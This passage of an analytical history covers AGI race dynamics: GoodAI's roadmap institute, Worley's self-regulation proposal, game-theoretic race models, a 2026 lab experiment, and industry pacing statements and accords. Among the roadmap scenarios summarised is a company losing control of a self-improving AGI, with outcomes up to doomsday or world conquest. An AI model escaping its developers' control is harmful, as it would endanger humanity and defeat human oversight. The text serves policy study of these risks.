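Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* dealt mainly with companies and proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AGI, a voluntary body that would reward members and shun firms that stayed out. Worley cited precedents including the American Medical Association, advertising standards bodies and the LEED certificates for green buildings. An AGI body could certify safety work and coordinate projects that would otherwise compete. It would also let safety experts manage the industry before less qualified people took over the job. But Worley thought it might shut out good researchers, draw money away from technical work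 or make it look as if more was being done than really was.

To show what such a body would have to achieve, Worley imagined two companies that each spend $1 trillion on AGI to reach a market worth $4 trillion. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the racer takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, and the other loses its $1 trillion. If both race or both hold back, they split the market and make $1 trillion each. A company therefore ends up $2 trillion better off by racing, whatever its rival does, so only a penalty above $2 trillion would deter it.

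With these numbers, the two companies earn the same when both race as when both hold back, so they have no reason to set up a body that could fine them trillions. Worley did not discuss this problem. He treated the danger of unsafe AGI as a harm to humanity that the companies ignore. If they instead expected a one in four chance that racing would end in a disaster that wiped out all revenue, two racing companies would expect $0.5 trillion each instead of $1 trillion. That would give them a motive to agree, and a penalty above $1.5 trillion would be enough to make them keep the agreement.

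Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch only half of all secret racers, the penalty in Worley's original example has to exceed $4 trillion, the value of the entire market. Worley suggested combining fines with inspections, public pressure, shared discoveries and the compulsory shutdown of any AGI built outside the agreement. Because some of these measures would need the power of a state, and armed forces might be racing too, Worley wanted an intergovernmental organisation to work alongside the industry's own.

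The precedents also suggest that companies accept this kind of scrutiny partly to avoid government regulation. According to Worley, TrustArc, which certifies companies' privacy practices, did well enough to keep most governments outside the European Union from regulating online privacy much. An AGI body would probably need a credible threat of legislation behind it, and the Prague and Tokyo groups had both worried about too much regulation.

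Worley named ten organisations that might take on the role, including the Partnership on AI, CSER and the Future of Life Institute, but not the AI Roadmap Institute.

### The judges' verdict

Rosa announced that the judges had found no entry to be a complete, robust solution to every pitfall of a race, but did not explain where the best ones fell short. This was a high standard for a competition that had also invited frameworks and discussion aids, and Aldana and Worley had both acknowledged the limits of their proposals. GoodAI said that its next round would probably set more concrete performance targets and test solutions for robustness. Such tests would have needed models or games, because nobody can run a trial race to AGI.

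Five of the winners discussed their ideas in August at the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague, which GoodAI co-organised. The session also included people from the chipmaker Nvidia, the US military research agency DARPA and a United Nations crime and justice institute, so some of the interests missing from the workshops were represented. Yampolskiy invited the winners to submit papers to a journal issue on coordination. The printed edition, *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy and Duettmann, 2020), included only one paper based on a winning entry, an expanded version of Turchin and Denkenberger's.

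### Three futures for company C1

GoodAI returned to roadmaps on 28 September 2018 with *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*. It accompanies a branching diagram about C1, the imaginary company from the Prague workshop, and follows the company through three scenarios.

In the unsafe race, C1 builds AGI while its rivals are still trying to. C1 grows anxious, deploys the system before ensuring that it is safe, and loses control of it. If the AGI improves itself too fast for its developers to keep up, the result is either doomsday or a coexistence in which some people merge with the AGI and others gain nothing. If it improves more slowly, it disrupts the economy, and the affected groups respond by joining C1 in a safety consortium, an alliance of developers that shares safety work. Together they bring the system back under control.

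Developers in the second scenario also compete, but they do a lot of safety work. They keep most research private, and their alliances start out as little more than public relations. If calls for collaboration succeed, developers move from low-stakes safety projects to building AGI together in "United AI", a global organisation modelled on the United Nations. All the available talent can then contribute to safety.

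If they work in secret instead, several AGIs may appear at about the same time, through a leak, a close finish or a decision to give the technology away. Their owners may fight for control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. Or C1 may keep a monopoly. It could then conquer the world, share the benefits, keep them for itself or quietly leave Earth to explore the universe.

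The last scenario is a smooth transition from narrow AI to AGI. Power shifts more slowly, governments increase support for people who lose their jobs, and developers may form a consortium for the safety of narrow AI, where they can build trust before the stakes rise. GoodAI noted that the consortium might leave out developers who pursue only AGI. GoodAI itself nearly fit that description.

GoodAI concluded that collaboration and a safety consortium, or even joint development, were among the keys to avoiding doomsday or a war between AGIs. It admitted that finding what would motivate developers to cooperate at every stage was still among the hardest problems. This was the question the Tokyo workshop had passed to the competition.

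Scenarios like these can show that an outcome is possible and identify the decisions that lead to it. They can also reveal a measure that helps in very different futures, which is how GoodAI arrived at the consortium. But GoodAI chose a few vivid and sometimes extreme examples, and a measure that helps in all of them may not help in the most likely futures.

Because the roadmap gives no probabilities, readers also can't tell how much a consortium would achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 50% without a consortium and 10% with one. If developers have an 80% chance of forming it, the overall risk is 18%. If the chance is 5%, the risk is 48%, and a safety plan that depends on a consortium would barely help. Which chance is closer to the truth depends on the developers' incentives, which the roadmap leaves out.

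GoodAI also did not describe a consortium that breaks up, admits a member that cheats, or loses to an outside rival. Some of the most important branches depend on something other than decisions about cooperation. In the unsafe race, humanity's fate depends on how fast the AGI improves itself, and several later outcomes depend on whether its owner is generous.

### The danger of talking about a race

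Other researchers were working on the same problem, and many of them knew the people at the Institute. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended the Tokyo workshop. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), dated a month later, they argued that describing AI development as a race is itself risky, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to consider other descriptions that would encourage collaboration.

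The 2013 model suggests how words could have this effect. People who hear that the winner will dominate everyone else have more reason to fear a rival's success, which raises enmity and lowers the leader's safety level. The Tokyo group had shared some of this concern, yet one of the competition's stated aims was to "raise awareness of the race". A headline that warns about a race can also encourage a country to try to win it. Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the winners' session in Prague, so he evidently did not think researchers should avoid the subject.

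### States and great powers

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that studies emerging technologies, paid far more attention to governments than the AI Roadmap Institute did. It held a workshop in San Francisco in August 2017, between the meetings in Prague and Tokyo. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reported estimates for the arrival of AGI that ranged from zero to 80 years, and recommended safety work that would be useful across that range. The Prague group had given similar advice, but Duettmann sensibly added that work that matters if AGI comes soon should get extra effort because it is the most urgent.

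Foresight devoted its 2018 meeting to coordination between great powers. Duettmann, Olga Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote the resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, with contributions from Stuart Armstrong and Yampolskiy. The paper repeats the Prague group's advice to start with low-stakes cooperation. It also calls GoodAI's competition a valuable contribution though not a complete solution, but this is hardly an independent judgement, since Afanasjeva directed the competition.

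They also asked whether old races offer lessons for a new one, and found three reasons to think that AGI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons:

- AI promises large profits, whereas the prospect of millions of deaths deters a nuclear attack.
- Nuclear weapons are so expensive that only governments can realistically build them, but small groups might be able to build AGI.
- Satellites can spot nuclear sites, while dangerous AI work may look just like harmless work.

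The second and third reasons depend on how much computing power AGI needs, which Duettmann and colleagues acknowledged was uncertain.

The white paper is also more specific about the competitors in the race than anything the Institute wrote. It draws on a 2017 survey that found 45 AGI projects, just over half of them in the United States and few with military connections. It discusses national AI strategies and warns American readers against treating China as a single actor with a single plan. GoodAI's roadmap, by contrast, mostly describes governments as supporting people without work.

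Duettmann and colleagues took up Cave's suggestion of presenting AI as a cooperative project, but doubted that new language would be enough to overcome the incentives to compete. They also thought that ordinary economic incentives might be too weak compared with the advantages of having AGI. Like GoodAI, they left finding better incentives to further research.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

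OpenAI, a leading developer, made a more concrete offer that spring in its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered on 10 April. Like the Institute, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

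In the 2013 model, a promise like this lets a leader with one rival take every precaution, because it knows that the rival will never undercut it. With more teams, the leader only has to worry about the nearest one that has made no such promise. OpenAI's offer also gave the leader a reason to be careful, because a reckless leader would not qualify for help.

The promise was weak because OpenAI kept every important judgement for itself, including whether a rival was safe enough and how close it was. It applied only if the other project got close before OpenAI did. In a tight race, where the model predicts the most corner-cutting, OpenAI could decide that it was level with its rival and carry on. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and no outside body could enforce them. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that no longer mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's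 *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

Even so, OpenAI had publicly committed to a condition under which it would stop trying to be the first to build AGI. GoodAI was also trying to build AGI and had spent two years asking developers to cooperate, but it made no similar commitment in its workshop reports or roadmap.

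## Later models, a 2026 experiment and the actual race, 2019 to 2026

The Institute's clearest influence was on academic modelling. In 2019, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, laid out a plan for studying AI races mathematically and cited both workshop reports. They took the problem of rogue teams from the Prague report, as well as the point that a race looks different depending on when people expect AGI. The Tokyo report was their source for the prospect of a winner-takes-all race and the warning that competition leads teams to neglect safety. They objected that the 2013 model left out how teams adapt to one another and how rewards and punishments might make them more careful. GoodAI had asked its prize entrants much the same question about incentives.

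### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues then built a model of this kind in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two teams work through a fixed number of development rounds. In each round, a team can play safe, which has a cost and moves it one step forward, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps (s > 1). The teams share a modest income from their products every round, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then loses its income for that round.

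Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional teams start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Teams imitate whoever earns more, so profitable strategies spread even if nobody calculates an equilibrium.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe teams finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also share it, but they finish s times sooner, so per round of work each earns s/2 and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Everyone is better off safe when

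1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter, because it depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of rival. A safe team earns 1/2 against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns s against a safe rival and s/2 against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads only when

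1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, all teams would be better off if they all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe teams earn 0.5 each and two unsafe teams earn only 0.3 each, but an unsafe team facing a safe one earns 0.6. Regulation helps between the thresholds. Above 0.78 teams become careful without it, and below 0.33 compulsory safety would lower their average earnings. With five teams the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless team.

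This is discouraging for the Institute's appeals to trust. Conditional teams do no better than always-safe ones in a short race, since an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it. At a risk of 0.6, even a team that is certain its rival will be safe earns more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues had concluded from their early results that a remedy would have to act on the speed of development. Inspections achieve little in a short race if they threaten only the income from products. Han and colleagues found that this remained true even when a team also lost its income for many later rounds, so an effective inspector would have to be able to take away the prize.

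The prospects for cooperation are better in long races. In the main example of Han and colleagues, with inspections removed, their formulas imply that conditional teams beat always-unsafe ones once the risk passes 25%, while always-safe teams need a risk of about 64% to do so. Retaliation works in a long race because there is time for it to hurt. The Prague group's plan to build cooperation in small steps therefore makes sense if the race is long and developers will stop cooperating with a partner that cheats.

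The model's weakest part is its treatment of harm. Only the unsafe team suffers from its own disaster, which is why Han and colleagues could recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races. They also tried a version in which the rival shares the loss, though it also leaves out harm to the public. Sharing the loss made little difference in short races, where a safe team facing an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose.

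With s at 1.5, counting outsiders' losses lowers the lower threshold from 0.33 to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much in a disaster as the team responsible. If they lose nine times as much, it falls to about 0.03, which removes most of the range in which regulation seemed harmful. The upper threshold stays at 0.78 because teams ignore what outsiders lose.

### A race in the laboratory

The work described so far is theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar game. Participants were recruited online and matched in pairs, and each ran a company developing a technology. A safe choice moved the company one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose safely and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival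 chose unsafely. Games lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew in advance which round would be the last.

The company ahead at the end won 100, and tied companies split the prize. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

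The experiment supported neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered beforehand. They expected participants to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. They added the 10% condition later. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs may explain the first result. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival is always safe. A company that makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step. At a maximum risk of 90%, that choice adds only a 10% chance of a setback, so the company's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both companies stay safe. At a maximum of 60%, the expected payoff is about 103. The incentive to take one small risk was therefore almost the same in both conditions. Two companies that were always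 unsafe could expect much less, about 27 each at 60% and 7 each at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The most reliable pattern was that participants responded to their rival's last move. Among those who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who started by playing unsafe also tended to play unsafe later.

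The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose unsafe more often after a round in which both had played safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those who were behind chose unsafe slightly less often, according to the estimates. The behaviour can be explained without the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han describe. Finishing half a step behind meant losing the entire prize, so someone interested only in money had good reason to match an unsafe rival.

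The experiment is some evidence that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, but it cannot show how much of that conduct competition causes, because every participant had a rival. The patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not isolate cause and effect, because each player's choices shaped the other's. The participants were also not AI developers and risked only their own earnings from a short game. An AI company has regulators, a reputation and many competitors, and its mistakes can hurt other people.

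### When rivals can agree to slow down

By 2026 the leaders of real AI companies were discussing the problem openly. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central claim was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh list 1,386 signatories and describe it as a request for the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing.

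Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. ABC News covered his call on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, but Amodei now thought that investing in safety was not enough without a slower pace. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Like GoodAI in 2017, Anthropic was asking its competitors to hold back while remaining in the race itself.

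Fudenberg and Koh asked whether companies could keep to a slower pace without a government forcing them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the changing risk the firms really face:

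| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not a permanent joint slowdown |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at full speed whatever happens |

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

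Trust matters in the middle range. Both firms prefer pacing there, but neither can bring it about alone, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Talks, public commitments and the other confidence-building measures that the Institute favoured could change those expectations, but they cannot make a joint slowdown last when the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

Even when the danger is high, the leading firm keeps racing if capabilities are already so far ahead of safety that it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The best time for an agreement is therefore before the gap becomes large. To address hidden progress, Fudenberg and Koh propose letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, follow a company's internal work.

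More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. Their accounts are some evidence that the gap was already growing, but they aren't a survey of either company and don't prove that competition was to blame. The reported fears did, however, concern unreleased models, which are the hardest for rivals and regulators to observe.

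### An accord without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the closest thing to the Institute's safety consortium. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes the accord as having four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. It covers more of the leading contestants than anyone at the Prague or Tokyo workshops could represent. But auditing each company's precautions is less ambitious than sharing safety work or building AGI together, and all six signatories are American.

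Gan estimated how much a speed limit might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three companies race from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a limit, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the share of computing power that all three spent on making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%. If every company instead had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without a common rule to slow the race, the probability would fall only to 53.6%.

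These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies the future of AI, and fitted the strength of competition to match the assumed speed. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for first place and the rest to companies ignoring the danger they create for each other. The contest's share falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan also found that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so Anthropic could not achieve much by following Amodei's advice on its own.

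One of Gan's results goes against the usual warning that open code makes a race closer. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no race to win. Bostrom had worried about openness that reduces the leader's advantage without eliminating it. His case more closely matches what companies do, since they publish more slowly and less completely than Gan's result assumes.

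In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed much more than an accord. It called for an agreement among the major powers, a verified slowdown by the United States and China, and a delay of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. GoodAI's 2018 roadmap described a global body that would build AGI. The 2026 plan would instead have several developers slow down together, which is closer to what the Tokyo group meant by managing a race. The project acknowledged that governments would probably not listen.

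### The forecasts of 2017 and the story about China

Rosa and colleagues had guessed in Tokyo that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might begin around 2032. A race was recognised much sooner, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by stating that the country was racing for global dominance in AI. It is still unclear whether the winner will take everything. In late 2026 several companies were competing at the front, as in the co-evolutionary race the Tokyo group had described.

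Their assumption that AGI would need a large, well-funded project has held up better, which would help an alliance or a regulator. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone at $13 billion and American spending on data centres at hundreds of billions.

The fear of overregulation looks misplaced, at least in the United States. The bigger obstacle to safety rules there was the race itself, or what companies said about it. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for measures including faster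 data centre construction and looser copyright rules. By November 2026, though, Amodei (2026) was proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of intervention now worry that it would mainly protect established companies, a more specific concern than the Tokyo group's comparison with bans on alcohol.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part in both of the Institute's workshops, helped to document this history in a forthcoming paper with the Transformer article's author and two others. The article draws on that paper. They trace the story back to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had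 been making a sales pitch.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become true if enough people act on it. His argument builds on the warning he and Cave gave in 2018 about the language of races. Some evidence supports his view. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Government plans also don't fully show what companies will do, or what the government would do if AGI seemed close. The evidence is stronger against a state-led Chinese sprint to AGI than against any competition at all.

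Supporters of regulation also share some of the blame. Transformer describes Amodei as one of the main people to promote the belief that the first country to build powerful AI could dominate the others. He called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and warned that it "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Wanting to slow AI down is consistent with wanting to keep an authoritarian government from leading, but the second aim makes it harder to persuade that government to join a slowdown.

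### The Institute after 2018

The prize competition did not grow into the series that GoodAI had planned. GoodAI's page for the General AI Challenge lists only two rounds, one on machines that learn gradually and one called "Solving the AI Race". It does not include the planned tougher round, which was supposed to test solutions for robustness. The race round's prizes came to 0.3% of the money set aside for the whole challenge. It is unclear when, or whether, the Institute formally closed.

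The Institute's reports had a documented effect on the early work of Han and colleagues, and Han later helped run the 2026 experiment. The company statements, news reports and studies of the 2026 race described above show no effect of the reports on any law or company policy. Some later ideas resemble the Institute's, such as a safety alliance among competitors, but this is weak evidence of influence because many people were working on the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh ask nearly the same question as the Tokyo group. They cite the 2013 model and the later work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but neither of the Institute's workshop reports.
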